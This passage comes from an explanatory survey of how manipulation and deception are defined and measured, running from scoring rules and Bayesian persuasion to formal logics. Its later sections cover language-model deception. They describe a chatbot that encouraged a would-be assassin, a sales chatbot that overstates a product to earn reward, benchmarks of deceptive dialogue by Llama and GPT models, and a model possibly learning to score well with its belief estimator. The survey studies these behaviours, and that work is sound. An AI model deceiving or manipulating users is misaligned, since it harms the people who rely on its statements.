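Schervish's method also covers all proper scoring rules. A scoring rule penalises a forecaster based on her forecast and what happens. It is proper if honestly reporting her belief minimises her expected penalty under that belief.

*Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) shows how to turn almost any decision problem into a proper scoring rule. A forecaster reports a belief, someone takes the best action for that belief, and the forecaster's penalty is the resulting loss. An honest report leads to the action she considers best, so she can't expect to do better by lying. The decision loss d(p, q) is the extra penalty she expects if she believes p and reports q. For the threshold decision, any report on the same side of the threshold as her belief is as good as an honest one.

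Some natural measures of error, such as absolute error, are not proper. Suppose a forecaster believes 0.9 and her penalty is the absolute difference between her report and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. She expects a penalty of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 if she reports honestly, but only 0.1 if she reports 1. Levinstein gives the example of a random draw from an urn that holds one red, one green and one blue ball. Whichever ball is drawn, someone who gives each colour a probability of 1/3 has a total absolute error of 4/3, while someone who absurdly gives each colour 0 has a total of only 1.

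Any decision loss can be written in terms of V(p), the highest expected utility that someone with belief p can get. The expected utility of any one action is linear in the probabilities. V is the highest of these linear functions at each belief, so it is convex. The linear function for the action a_q touches V at q, and the loss d(p, q) is the height of V above that function at p. Mathematicians call a measure of this form a Bregman divergence.

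The construction also works in reverse. Savage and others had characterised proper scoring rules by means of convex functions, and Grünwald and Dawid build a decision problem from a given one. Dawid (2007), in *The geometry of proper scoring rules*, develops the resulting geometry. Frankel and Kamenica prove that a measure is the decision loss of some problem exactly when it has three properties:

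- it is 0 when the two beliefs are the same;
- it is never negative;
- when a decision-maker receives two pieces of news, the expected total of the two changes in belief is the same in either order.

The third property holds for decision losses because the decision-maker ends up with the same information, and so the same expected utility, whichever order the information arrives in. Suppose an agency gives a flood a probability of 0.5. A preliminary forecast would change this to 0.25 or 0.75, with equal chances, and a final observation would reveal the truth. If we measure each change by its absolute size and the final observation comes first, the total is 0.5, because the forecast then changes nothing. If the forecast comes first, the expected total is 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625. With squared changes, the expected total is 0.25 in both orders.

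A metric is a distance for which going through an intermediate point is never shorter than going directly. Frankel and Kamenica show that no metric on beliefs can be a decision loss. This excludes the L1 distance, the straight-line distance and the total gap in cumulative probability. The squared Aitchison distance, which isn't a metric, can't be a decision loss either. With q fixed, a decision loss is V minus a linear function of p, so it has to be convex in p, and the squared Aitchison distance isn't convex. This doesn't count against Feys's use of it, because his weights determine prices rather than describe beliefs about uncertain states.

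A metric may still rank the possible results correctly. Straight-line distance ranks the group's possible beliefs in the same order as squared distance does. It therefore shows which lies benefit someone whose loss is the squared distance, but it gives the wrong size for her gain.

### Distances that disagree

A decision loss can rank one belief as worse than another when the L1 distance, or a different decision loss, ranks it as better. Suppose Ines gives a wet year a probability of 0.1 and a dry year 0.9. The table compares two possible group beliefs with hers, and the last two rows concern a precaution against a wet year.

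| Measure | Group believes (0, 1) | Group believes (0.3, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| L1 distance | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Average loss over all thresholds | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | infinite | 0.116 |
| Decision loss at t = 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Decision loss at t = 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |

The first belief is half as far from Ines's as the second in L1 distance, but under it the farmers would plant no rice, so their utility in a wet year would be minus infinity. For a precaution, which belief leads to the wrong choice depends on the price. If it costs 0.05, Ines wants it, and the farmers skip it only under the first belief. If it costs 0.2, she doesn't want it, and the farmers buy it only under the second.

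Frankel and Kamenica exclude infinite cases like this one from their definition of the value of news. A person who gives an event a probability of 0 can't later reach 0.1 by Bayes' rule, so no news could have infinite value. A lie can move beliefs in the opposite direction, by convincing a group that a possible event is impossible.

### An upper bound for every bounded decision

Infinite losses can't occur if utilities are bounded. When every utility lies between 0 and 1, the decision loss is at most the L1 distance between p and q, whatever the decision. To prove this, let a be the best action under p and b the best action under q. Then

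d(p, q) = E_p[u(a) − u(b)] ≤ E_p[u(a) − u(b)] − E_q[u(a) − u(b)].

The inequality holds because b is at least as good as a under q, so the last term subtracts a number that is zero or negative. The right-hand side equals

Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)(u(a, i) − u(b, i)),

where u(a, i) is the utility of action a in state i. The difference between two utilities is never more than 1 in size, so this sum is at most Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|, which is the L1 distance.

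In general, the bound can't be tighter. Suppose a group has to guess which of two states is true, and a correct guess is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. If p gives the first state probability 0.6 and q gives it 0.499, a group that acts on q guesses the second state. The decision loss under p is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the L1 distance between p and q is 0.202.

No similar lower bound exists, because a large difference in belief may not affect the action. At t = 0.5, beliefs of 0.51 and 1 are almost 1 apart in L1 distance but have a decision loss of 0. If one action is best in every state, even two people who are certain of different states lose nothing by acting on each other's beliefs.

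The upper bound limits how much the affected agent can lose from a lie, judged by the belief it would have held after honest reports. In a group of a hundred, the third flood expert's exaggeration moved the average by 0.004, an L1 distance of 0.008. The agency can therefore lose at most 0.008 of the range between the best and worst outcomes, judged by its honest belief. The same limit doesn't apply to the influencer's gain, because she judges the result by her own belief. When the lie moved the group from 0.49 to 0.51, the group lost 0.01 by its honest belief, but the influencer gained 0.4.

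### Forecasts for unknown decision-makers

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) studies whether a single forecaster can serve every decision-maker without knowing what decisions they face. The forecaster publishes a long series of probabilities, and each agent takes the action that would be best if the latest one were correct. An agent's regret is her total loss minus what she would have lost by following the best fixed forecast, such as the base rate. The forecaster tries to keep regret low for all agents with bounded losses at once.

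A forecaster can keep every agent's regret low by publishing calibrated forecasts, meaning that events given a probability of 30% happen 30% of the time, and so on for other probabilities. The worst regret across agents is at most a small constant times the L1 calibration error, so an L1 measure works for every agent here, as it does in the bound on decision loss. For yes-or-no events, *U-Calibration* also gives a randomised forecasting method under which regret grows only with the square root of the number of forecasts. Regret per forecast then shrinks toward 0, as it would if each agent ran her own learning algorithm.

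*Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026) points out that this comparison isn't equally good for all agents. Some face decisions where learning for themselves could keep their regret well below the square-root rate, so they may have reason to ignore the public forecasts.

These guarantees apply to a forecaster who has no interest in what the agents do. They also require a series of outcomes to learn from, which a panel giving advice on a single eruption doesn't have.

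### Experts with a stake in the decision

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the expert has nothing else to gain from her report. Wüthrich, York and Parkes, in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, study experts who receive payments for accuracy and also have a stake in the decision. In one of their examples, a city will invest 30 million dollars in flood barriers, plus 100 million times the average probability its experts give to a severe flood within five years. It has 20 experts and a budget of 5 million dollars to pay them. An expert who reports r receives

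(1/12)(or − r²/2 + 1) million dollars,

where o is 1 if the flood happens and 0 if it doesn't. A report of 0.9 therefore earns about $125,000 if there is a flood and $50,000 if there isn't.

An expert with no stake in the investment does best by reporting honestly. But suppose that she also earns a tenth of a cent for every dollar the city invests. If she raises her report by x, the investment rises by 5x million dollars and she earns an extra 5,000x dollars from her stake. Her expected payment for accuracy falls by (x²/24) million dollars, which is less than she gains when x is small. Her best lie is to add 0.06 to her honest report, if there is room to do so. This raises the investment by $300,000. She earns an extra $300 from her stake and gives up $150 in expected payments for accuracy. A larger budget would make her best lie smaller, but no finite budget would reduce it to 0.

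Wüthrich and colleagues prove that this problem affects every combination of payments and decision rule, unless the decision the city wants to make ignores the experts' beliefs. They measure manipulation by how far the actual decision is from the target, the decision the city would make if it knew those beliefs. When stakes are small, the worst case is at least about

(1/16) × (γ/β) × Δ.

Here γ is the experts' total stake per dollar of investment, β is the budget, and Δ is the target's sensitivity, or how much the target changes as the experts' beliefs change one after another. If there are n experts and the target rises with their average belief at slope ℓ, the manipulation grows roughly as (γ/β) × ℓ²/n. The slope is squared because a steeper rule gives each expert more reason to exaggerate and makes each exaggeration move the decision further.

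They also design payments that come close to this limit for a family of piecewise-linear targets. The payments give the strongest incentives for accuracy where the decision responds most to the reports. The city can reduce manipulation further by hiring more experts on the same budget, but each expert then has less reason to work hard on her forecast.

Threshold decisions are the hardest to protect. If the target jumps by an amount D at some belief, then for some expert beliefs the actual decision misses the target by at least D/16, however large the budget and however small the stakes. For example, suppose a city wants to build a barrier if and only if the experts' average probability is at least 0.5. The target probability of building jumps from 0 to 1, so for some expert beliefs the actual probability is off by at least 1/16. Smoothing the jump doesn't avoid the problem, because the smoothed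 rule misses the target near the threshold.

This measure of manipulation starts from a decision, but it compares decisions by how close they are. Investing a million dollars too much therefore counts the same as investing a million too little, even if one mistake would harm the city far more.

The city can prevent manipulation entirely if the experts' stakes come from bribes and the briber cares only about profit. Suppose a construction company earns 5% of the investment and offers one of the 20 experts the same tenth of a cent per dollar. The expert's resulting lie earns the company about $15,000, but the bribe applies to the whole investment of at least $30 million and so costs at least $30,000. Wüthrich and colleagues calculate that, with n experts, a payment budget of $100/n million is enough to make all such bribes unprofitable in this example. The budget is $100 million with one expert,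 $5 million with 20 and $1 million with 100.

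## Persuading a single decision-maker

In economists' standard model of persuasion, an influencer can change the affected agent's decision even though she knows exactly what he wants. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. A city, by contrast, may not know that the experts advising it have a stake in its decision.

The judge has to convict or acquit a defendant. She gets a utility of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent and, by assumption, does what the prosecutor prefers. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whatever the truth. Both initially believe that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to run and which witnesses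 to call. The judge knows what he chose, and the law requires him to report the full result honestly.

Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of the time. Out of 100 defendants, the prosecutor's best investigation points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. In these 60 cases, the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty rises to 0.5, and she convicts. In the other 40, it falls to 0, and she acquits.

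No investigation can do better, because Bayes' rule requires the average of the judge's later beliefs to equal her starting belief of 0.3. She convicts only when her belief is at least 0.5, so if she convicts in a share c of cases, her average belief is at least 0.5c, which means c can't exceed 0.6. To reach 0.6, the prosecutor has to leave her exactly indifferent whenever she convicts and certain of innocence whenever she acquits.

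Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes' rule puts no other limit on how an influencer can spread the affected agent's beliefs. The most he can get can therefore be found from a graph of his expected payoff at each belief she might hold. It is the height, at her starting belief, of the lowest concave curve that never falls below the graph. For the prosecutor, this curve rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5, so its height at the starting belief of 0.3 is 0.6.

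### Measuring the effect on the judge

The table compares three possible investigations. The first four rows are numbers of people or verdicts per 100 defendants.

| | None | Prosecutor's best | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convictions | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Innocent people convicted | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Guilty people acquitted | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct verdicts | 70 | 70 | 100 |
| Average belief in guilt | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
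| Average absolute change in belief | 0 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Average squared error of belief | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0 |

A closeness-based account needs a target. If the target is certainty of guilt, which would suit the prosecutor, the judge's average distance from it is 0.7 in all three columns, because her average belief never changes. If we measure how far her belief moves in either direction, full disclosure influences her more, though it gets the prosecutor only half as many convictions. Any distance that is convex in her new belief also ranks full disclosure highest, because full disclosure spreads her beliefs as widely as possible. If the target is the truth, the prosecutor seems to have helped her, since her squared error falls from 0.21 to 0.15.

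However, her verdicts don't improve, because the prosecutor's investigation prevents 30 wrongful acquittals but causes 30 wrongful convictions. The evidence has no value to her as measured by her decision loss, because she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting whenever it changes her verdict. Its value to the prosecutor, measured by his own preferences, is 0.6.

A stricter judge would be in the same position. If she convicted only at 0.9, the prosecutor's best investigation would lead her to convict a third of the defendants, nine in ten of whom would be guilty. By her own standards, she would still do no better than if she acquitted everyone. The gain in accuracy helps only someone facing a different decision. An official who uses the same evidence with a threshold of 0.4 does benefit, because a belief of 0.5 is above her threshold rather than at it.

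### The choice of baseline

Under a decision-based account, whether the prosecutor harmed the judge also depends on the baseline, the situation we compare the actual result with. Compared with no investigation, he did her no harm, because a judge who follows Bayes' rule could always ignore the evidence and so can't do worse on average. But she reached 30 fewer correct verdicts in every 100 than she would have with full disclosure. In the flood cases, the baseline was what the agency would have believed after honest reports. The prosecutor does report honestly, so by that baseline he didn't manipulate her.

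Doval and Smolin (2021), in *Persuasion and Welfare*, use the first baseline to judge policies such as credit ratings, which affect many different people. They give conditions under which some policy makes at least one person better off than no information would, and nobody worse off. The prosecutor's investigation fails this test if we count the defendants as well as the judge, because it leads her to convict 30 of the 70 innocent defendants, all of whom she would otherwise have acquitted.

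Full disclosure can be too demanding a baseline. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) describes Lazear's model of speed traps. Suppose 20 police officers can each patrol one mile of a 100-mile road. Speeding is worth 30 to a driver on each mile, and the fine is 100, so drivers speed wherever the chance of a patrol is below 0.3. If the police choose their miles at random, the chance is 0.2 everywhere, and drivers speed on the whole road. If they publish their exact locations, drivers speed on 80 miles. If they announce only that all 20 officers are in a specified 66-mile stretch, the chance there is just over 0.3, and drivers speed only on the other 34 miles.

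The announcement is true and leaves drivers slightly better off than random patrols do, with an expected gain of 1,020 instead of 1,000. If drivers knew the exact patrol locations, they would gain 2,400. The police therefore leave drivers 1,380 worse off than the full-disclosure baseline by keeping the locations secret, but few people would call that manipulation.

Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that systematic harm to the targets of persuasion suggests that they aren't fully rational. In one of their examples, a lobbyist can fund a study to influence a politician. The lobbyist's ideal policy is a weighted average of the socially best policy and a fixed one that suits his employer. He does best to fund a fully revealing study if the socially best policy has more than half the weight, and no study if it has less. He never gains by funding a slanted one. If industries do fund slanted studies,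 the explanation may be that their audience isn't fully rational, that the industries can distort the results afterwards, or that their payoffs differ from those in the example.

The converse doesn't follow, because people who reason badly don't always lose from persuasion. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) studies someone who acts on a biased belief instead of the one Bayes' rule would give her. In its model, persuasion doesn't leave her worse off than no persuasion, but in one example she does worse when the influencer knows about her bias than when he mistakes her for a Bayesian.

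### When honesty isn't enough

If the prosecutor could say anything, he would call every defendant guilty, so the judge would learn nothing from him and would always acquit. The duty to report honestly therefore raises his conviction rate from 0 to 60%. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other form of communication would give an influencer more. They justify the assumption of honest reporting with *Brady v. Maryland*, in which the US Supreme Court held in 1963 that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. In the model, the prosecutor can still choose not to run a test that might produce such evidence.

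True statements can also lead to worse choices, and false ones to better choices. Franke and van Rooij (2015), in *Strategies of Persuasion, Manipulation and Propaganda*, give an example with six equally likely states. A safe action always yields 2, and a risky one yields −1, 1, 3, 7, −1 and 1 in states 1 to 6. The risky action yields about 1.67 on average, so the decision-maker chooses the safe one. If she learns that states 5 and 6 are false, the average for the risky action rises to 2.5, and she switches. If state 1 is true, this accurate information leaves her with −1 instead of 2. If state 3 is true, someone who falsely told her that state 4 was true would lead her to take the risky action and get 3 instead of 2.

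They argue that an ideally rational listener would distrust the information about states 5 and 6 if she knew the speaker wanted her to take the risk whatever the truth was. Like Kamenica and Gentzkow, they conclude that someone who wants to manipulate people against their own interests has to exploit a weakness, such as a limited ability to reason about the speaker's strategy.

In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2020) distinguishes lying, deception and damage. Lying depends on the accepted meaning of a statement's words, deception on how the audience interprets the statement, and damage on the consequences. People can deceive without lying, or lie without deceiving anyone. Sobel also gives conditions under which deception must do damage, which implies that a belief-based test and a decision-based test can disagree when those conditions don't hold.

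### Influence, persuasion and deception in logic

Several researchers have defined these terms in formal logic, which can represent what the influencer knows and intends. *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs* (Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which John, who has back pain, reads a sales bot's message promising a painkiller that causes no dependency. The model represents the bot as knowing that the drug is addictive. John believes the message, buys the drug and starts taking it. His wife Ann then finds out that the pills are dangerous and removes them.

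The logic describes possible courses of events, each of which is good, bad or neutral for each agent. An agent believes a proposition if it is true in every course of events that she considers plausible. An optimistic agent chooses an action whose best plausible outcome is at least as good as that of any other action, while a pessimistic agent compares the worst outcomes. The main definitions are:

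- **Influence:** an agent knowingly makes sure that another agent, if rational, will bring about a result that wasn't inevitable.
- **Persuasion:** an agent knowingly makes sure that another agent will believe a proposition, when this wasn't inevitable.
- **Deception:** an agent persuades another of a proposition that the persuader believes is false.

Influence depends on what the other agent chooses, while persuasion depends on what she believes. A theorem connects the two. If one agent persuades another that a certain action may turn out well and that no other action will, the persuader also influences her to choose that action, provided the persuader knows that she is optimistic and can choose it. The bot influences John in this way. Ann influences him by taking away the option, without persuading him of anything.

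All three definitions require the influencer to know what she is bringing about, but none requires her to hide it. The affected agent's interests matter only when Bonnet and colleagues divide deception into kinds. Deception is malevolent if the deceiver expects the false belief to be bad for the other agent, benevolent if she expects it to be good, and reckless if she doesn't know. The logic doesn't compare this outcome with what would have happened otherwise, so if a doctor lies to a patient whose future she expects to be bad whatever he believes, the lie counts as malevolent even if it makes nothing worse.

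The logic also has no probabilities, and an agent brings about only what her choice guarantees. So the prosecutor doesn't count as influencing the judge to convict when he chooses an investigation, because he can't be sure that it will point to guilt. Bonnet and colleagues plan to add degrees of belief.

### Concealment as a condition

Two of the same researchers had earlier defined manipulation itself. For Leturc and Bonnet (2020), in *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations*, an agent manipulates a victim by deliberately using him to get a result while making sure to conceal this from him. The name BIAT comes from "bringing it about that". Let Dᵢ mean that agent i deliberately brings something about, Aⱼ that agent j's actions lead to it, and Kⱼ that j knows it. The core of the definition is then

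Dᵢ(Aⱼφ ∧ ¬Kⱼ Dᵢ Aⱼφ).

In words, i deliberately brings it about that j's actions lead to the result φ and that j doesn't know that i deliberately brought this about. Other versions cover preventing an action or making sure the victim doesn't believe he is being used.

Leturc and Bonnet's logic separates deliberate effects from side effects. If a driver crashes his car for the insurance money and someone dies, the crash was deliberate but the death was not. Similarly, an influencer who foresees a change in someone's behaviour but doesn't aim at it hasn't manipulated them. Bonnet and colleagues' logic doesn't make this distinction, so any effect that an influencer knowingly guarantees can count as influence.

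This definition depends on the victim's choice, the influencer's intention and concealment, and it doesn't require the victim to acquire a new belief. In one of the paper's examples, a hacker attacks a computer network by cutting off a node's messages while making sure that the node doesn't detect the attack.

An advertiser who openly tries to sell something influences buyers without manipulating them, but he does manipulate them if he uses subliminal images. If John knows that the sales bot's message is meant to make him buy and use the drug, the message doesn't manipulate him either. It still deceives him under Leturc and Bonnet's separate definition, which covers a lie that hides the speaker's real belief. The judge knows why the prosecutor chose his investigation, so he doesn't manipulate her. The flood agency is manipulated if the hotel owner secretly steers its decision.

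Their definition of coercion replaces concealment with a requirement that the influencer make sure the victim knows about the influence. They have in mind a robber with a gun, but the formula doesn't include pressure or threats. In their example of an online shop, a customer counts as coerced if he buys a product knowing that the seller deliberately got him to buy it. An honest advertiser who makes his purpose obvious could also count as coercing his customers.

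### Tracking beliefs through a dialogue

Manipulation can also happen gradually. Brännström, Sakama and Nieves (2025), in *Formal Verification of Manipulation Dialogues*, present a framework for detecting it in a conversation. Each statement is an argument with a strength, which supporting arguments raise and attacking arguments lower. The framework also records which arguments and connections each participant believes at each step. Manipulation has three conditions:

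- **Belief change:** the strength of some argument, as the affected agent sees it, crosses a threshold set by the modeller.
- **Intention:** the influencer believes in advance that the affected agent will come to believe the argument.
- **Concealment:** the influencer's statement affects the argument through a chain of other arguments, and the affected agent doesn't believe that the two are directly connected.

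The influencer may be truthful, lying or bluffing, which here means asserting something that she neither believes nor disbelieves.

The example comes from a real case in which a chatbot encouraged a man who later tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. He tells the chatbot that he thinks assassinating her is his purpose. In the model he doesn't yet believe this claim, because its strength for him is 0.2, below the threshold of 0.3. The chatbot replies that this is very wise, and the strength rises to 0.8. He asks why, which the model treats as an attack on the reply, and the strength falls to 0.4. The chatbot counters his question by answering that he is very well trained, and the strength returns to 0.8. The framework classifies the result as successful manipulation because the last answer restores his belief that the plan is wise, but only indirectly, by removing his doubt.

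This definition is based on belief. The threshold marks the point at which the person being persuaded believes something, but it isn't tied to any decision, and the framework has no measure of what is good or bad for that person. Its condition for intention is weaker than Leturc and Bonnet's, because expecting an effect is enough to count as intending it. The framework is hard to apply to a real conversation because only the statements are observable. The analyst has to infer or assume the beliefs, including those assigned to the chatbot.

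### Persuasion that does no harm

One objection to defining manipulation by a change in belief or choice is that honest and helpful persuasion changes both. The table lists what each logical definition requires.

| Definition | New belief | Effect on choice | Intention or knowledge | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence (Bonnet and colleagues) | no | yes | yes | no |
| Persuasion (Bonnet and colleagues) | yes, or a belief kept | no | yes | no |
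| Deception (Bonnet and colleagues) | yes, or a belief kept | no | yes, and the persuader believes the claim is false | no |
| Manipulation (Leturc and Bonnet) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Manipulation (Brännström and colleagues) | yes | no | yes | yes, through an indirect argument |

Suppose a doctor recommends a vaccine, and her patient objects that it might not be safe. She truthfully tells him that a large trial found no serious side effects, and he agrees to be vaccinated. Franke and van Rooij would call this manipulation, because they use the word for any purposeful influence, even when it benefits the target. Bonnet and colleagues would say that the doctor has persuaded and influenced her patient, which isn't a criticism, and that she hasn't deceived him. Leturc and Bonnet don't count this as manipulation, as long as she doesn't hide what she is trying to do.

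Under Brännström and colleagues' definition, she may well have manipulated him. His belief crossed the threshold, as she expected. Her evidence supports the recommendation only by answering his objection, so the concealment condition holds unless he also sees a direct connection between the evidence and the recommendation. Their poster about the framework, *Formal Verification of Manipulation in Human-Agent Interaction*, describes the three conditions as both necessary and sufficient, so neither her honesty nor anything else would exclude her.

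Now suppose the manufacturer pays the doctor, and she mentions only the favourable trial although a second one found a rare side effect. Bonnet and colleagues' definition of deception doesn't cover this if she believes everything she says. They accept that someone can mislead by telling the truth, but classify it as persuasion. It isn't necessarily manipulation under Leturc and Bonnet's definition either, because that definition is about concealing the influence. The patient knows that she is trying to get him to have the vaccine, and she conceals only her motive.

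A decision-based account can detect the problem only with the right baseline. The patient may still be better off than he would have been with no advice. But if the second trial would have changed his mind, his choice is worse than the one he would have made after hearing about both trials.

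## Defining deception and manipulation by AI agents

The logical definitions of manipulation require the influencer to intend an effect, or at least to expect it. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) defines deception and manipulation without mentioning intent, because it is hard to say what an AI system intends. The paper is about language agents, which are machine learning systems that act only by producing text.

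Their definition of deception comes from research on animal signals. An agent deceives a human if its message or silence leads the human to respond as if something false were true, and the response benefits the agent. An agent's communication is manipulative if the human responds in a way that benefits the agent for at least one of these reasons:

- the message bypassed the human's rational deliberation;
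- the human has adopted a faulty mental state, such as a false belief;
- the agent is putting pressure on the human, who faces a cost for not doing what it says.

The agent benefits if the response increases its reward, or whatever else it was trained to pursue. This requirement separates deception from error. A shop's chatbot makes an error if it gives the wrong opening hours and gains nothing from it. It deceives the customer if its reward depends on sales and it sells a phone by overstating the battery life.

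This account depends on what the human does and whether the agent benefits, but not on whether the human benefits. White lies therefore count as deception. Frightening pictures of the effects of smoking could count as manipulation, as could a story that plays on the reader's emotions. Kenton and colleagues accept that their definition of manipulation may be too broad, but for safety reasons they would rather know about such cases even when the human benefits.

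### Harm to beliefs and harm to outcomes

Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, start from what happens to the listener. In their example, Sam is selling a house and tells Luca about some of its features. Luca updates his beliefs based on his assumptions about how Sam chooses what to say. He then decides whether to sign up for a showing by choosing the action with the highest expected reward.

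They measure deception by Luca's regret, which compares his reward with what he would have received by acting on his prior beliefs:

regret = Σ E[r(s, a⁰ₜ)] − Σ E[r(s, aₜ)].

Here s is the true state of the world, r is the listener's reward, aₜ is his action at step t after listening to the speaker, and a⁰ₜ is the action he would have taken on his prior beliefs. The speaker is deceptive if regret is positive, altruistic if it is negative and neutral if it is zero. (The paper prints the two sums in the opposite order, which contradicts its own explanation.)

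The formula gives a decision-based account if the reward measures how well Luca's decision turns out for him, and a closeness-based account with the truth as the target if the reward measures how accurate his beliefs are.

To find out which version matches ordinary judgments, the researchers asked 50 people to rate how deceptive a speaker was on a scale from 1 to 5. Each person rated ten interactions in each of three situations. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with their ratings.

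| | Outcome regret | Belief regret | Combined | GPT-4's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a house | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Small talk between colleagues | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

Belief regret matched people's ratings better than outcome regret in every situation. The combined measure did best, but the researchers used regression to combine the two kinds of regret, and a fitted combination always matches the data used to fit it at least as well as either part does. The study also measured what people call deceptive, which isn't the same as what harms the listener.

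### A true statement that leads to a worse choice

Belief regret and outcome regret can change in opposite directions. Suppose Luca needs a garage, a garden and a dry basement, and gives each an independent probability of 0.5. Visiting a house with all three is worth 2 units to him, and visiting any other house is worth −1. The house in question has a garage and a garden, but its basement is damp. The table shows the effect of four things Sam might say, if Luca believes what he hears and infers nothing from what Sam leaves out. The total error is the sum of the differences between Luca's three probabilities and the truth.

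| Sam's statement | Total error | Probability of all three | Luca's choice | Luca's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 | 1/8 | stays at home | 0 |
| It has a garage and a garden (true) | 0.5 | 1/2 | visits | −1 |
| It has both, but the basement is damp (true) | 0 | 0 | stays at home | 0 |
| It has no garage (false) | 2 | 0 | stays at home | 0 |

When Sam mentions only the garage and the garden, Luca's average error per feature falls from 0.5 to about 0.17, but Luca wastes a trip. Sam is therefore altruistic by belief regret and deceptive by outcome regret. If Sam falsely says there is no garage, he is deceptive by belief regret but neutral by outcome regret, because Luca would have stayed home anyway.

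Weighting the three features differently wouldn't expose the selective statement, because none of Luca's beliefs about them becomes less accurate. The statement instead makes him less accurate about whether the house has everything he needs. A modeller could add this as a fourth proposition, but the total error would still fall unless it had more than about 2.7 times the weight of each of the others. The only reason to give it that much weight is that Luca's decision depends on it.

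*From Hallucination to Scheming*, a 2026 taxonomy of deception by language models, uses the term "pragmatic distortion" for true statements that mislead through framing, selective emphasis or implication.

Sobel (2023), in *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception*, worked out when a belief further from the truth leads to a worse choice, and the answer depends on the decision. Suppose a listener can accept or reject an offer, and accepting brings a fixed gain if the offer is good and a fixed loss if it is bad. If the offer is bad, a change in belief can harm him only if it raises his probability that the offer is good. Sam's selective statement raises this probability from 1/8 to 1/2.

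With logarithmic preferences, like those of the farmers Ines and Tom, only the probability of the true state matters. Luca's probability for the true state, a house with a garage, a garden and a damp basement, also rises from 1/8 to 1/2, so the same statement would help a listener with those preferences. If nothing is known about the listener's preferences, Sobel's test for damage is much stricter and requires the probability of every false state to rise by the same proportion.

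### Measuring deception in dialogue

When they turned to longer conversations, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, used a measure based only on beliefs. One language model plays a speaker such as the seller, another plays the listener, and a separate model estimates the listener's beliefs from the conversation. Belief misalignment is

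(‖φ − bₙ‖₁ − ‖φ − b₀‖₁)/n,

where φ lists the facts as 1 for true and 0 for false, and b₀ and bₙ are the listener's probabilities before and after the speaker's n statements. If Sam mentions the garage and the garden in a single statement, his score is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, which counts as the opposite of deception.

Twenty people rated 60 conversations about a house showing, nutrition advice, a charity appeal and the division of a set of items. The researchers compared their ratings with five measures:

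| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret: how far the listener's beliefs moved | 0.738 |
| Deception count: share of statements a model judged deceptive | 0.672 |
| Falsehood count: share of statements a model judged false | 0.609 |
| Deception rating: a model's rating from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |

With so few conversations, the gap between the top two measures is weak evidence that one is better. "Deceptive regret" here measures the size of a change in belief, whether or not it brings the listener closer to the truth. By this measure, Sam would be more deceptive if he disclosed everything than if he left out the damp. None of the five measures covers the listener's outcomes, so the comparison doesn't repeat the earlier test of belief regret against outcome regret.

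Eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and several versions of Llama 3.1, had an average misalignment of 0.41 without any instruction to deceive. Because the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, the scores are more useful for comparing models than for judging how far a listener was misled. Training a model to follow instructions had mixed effects. For the largest Llama model, this training lowered misalignment from 0.52 to 0.33 for nutrition advice but raised it from 0.20 to 0.67 for the house showing.

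Abdulhai and colleagues then trained a smaller Llama model to reduce misalignment in the house task. They used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a model to earn more reward.

| Seller model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Standard instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Reinforcement learning against misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

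Reinforcement learning reduced misalignment by 77.6% compared with the instruction-tuned version. The researchers say task performance did not suffer significantly, but the average task reward was about a quarter lower. Fine-tuning on filtered dialogues roughly halved misalignment and kept nearly all of the reward. Prompting a model to be truthful was unreliable, since the largest Llama model still scored 0.75.

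Training and testing both used a model's estimate of the listener's beliefs, so some of the improvement could come from learning to score well with the estimator. The measure is also a problem when a seller is rewarded for visits as well. A seller judged only on misalignment does best to tell Luca about the damp, but one also rewarded for visits may do better with the selective statement, which achieves two thirds of the possible gain in accuracy and still gets Luca to visit.

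### Belief and intention inferred from behaviour

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, bring intention back, but define both intention and belief by behaviour. Their games represent decisions, observations and payoffs as a graph of causes and effects. An agent believes a proposition if she acts as though she knows it is true and would have acted differently had she known it was false. One agent deceives another about a proposition when:

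- she intends to bring about the other's decision;
- the other believes the proposition, and it is false;
- she doesn't believe it herself.

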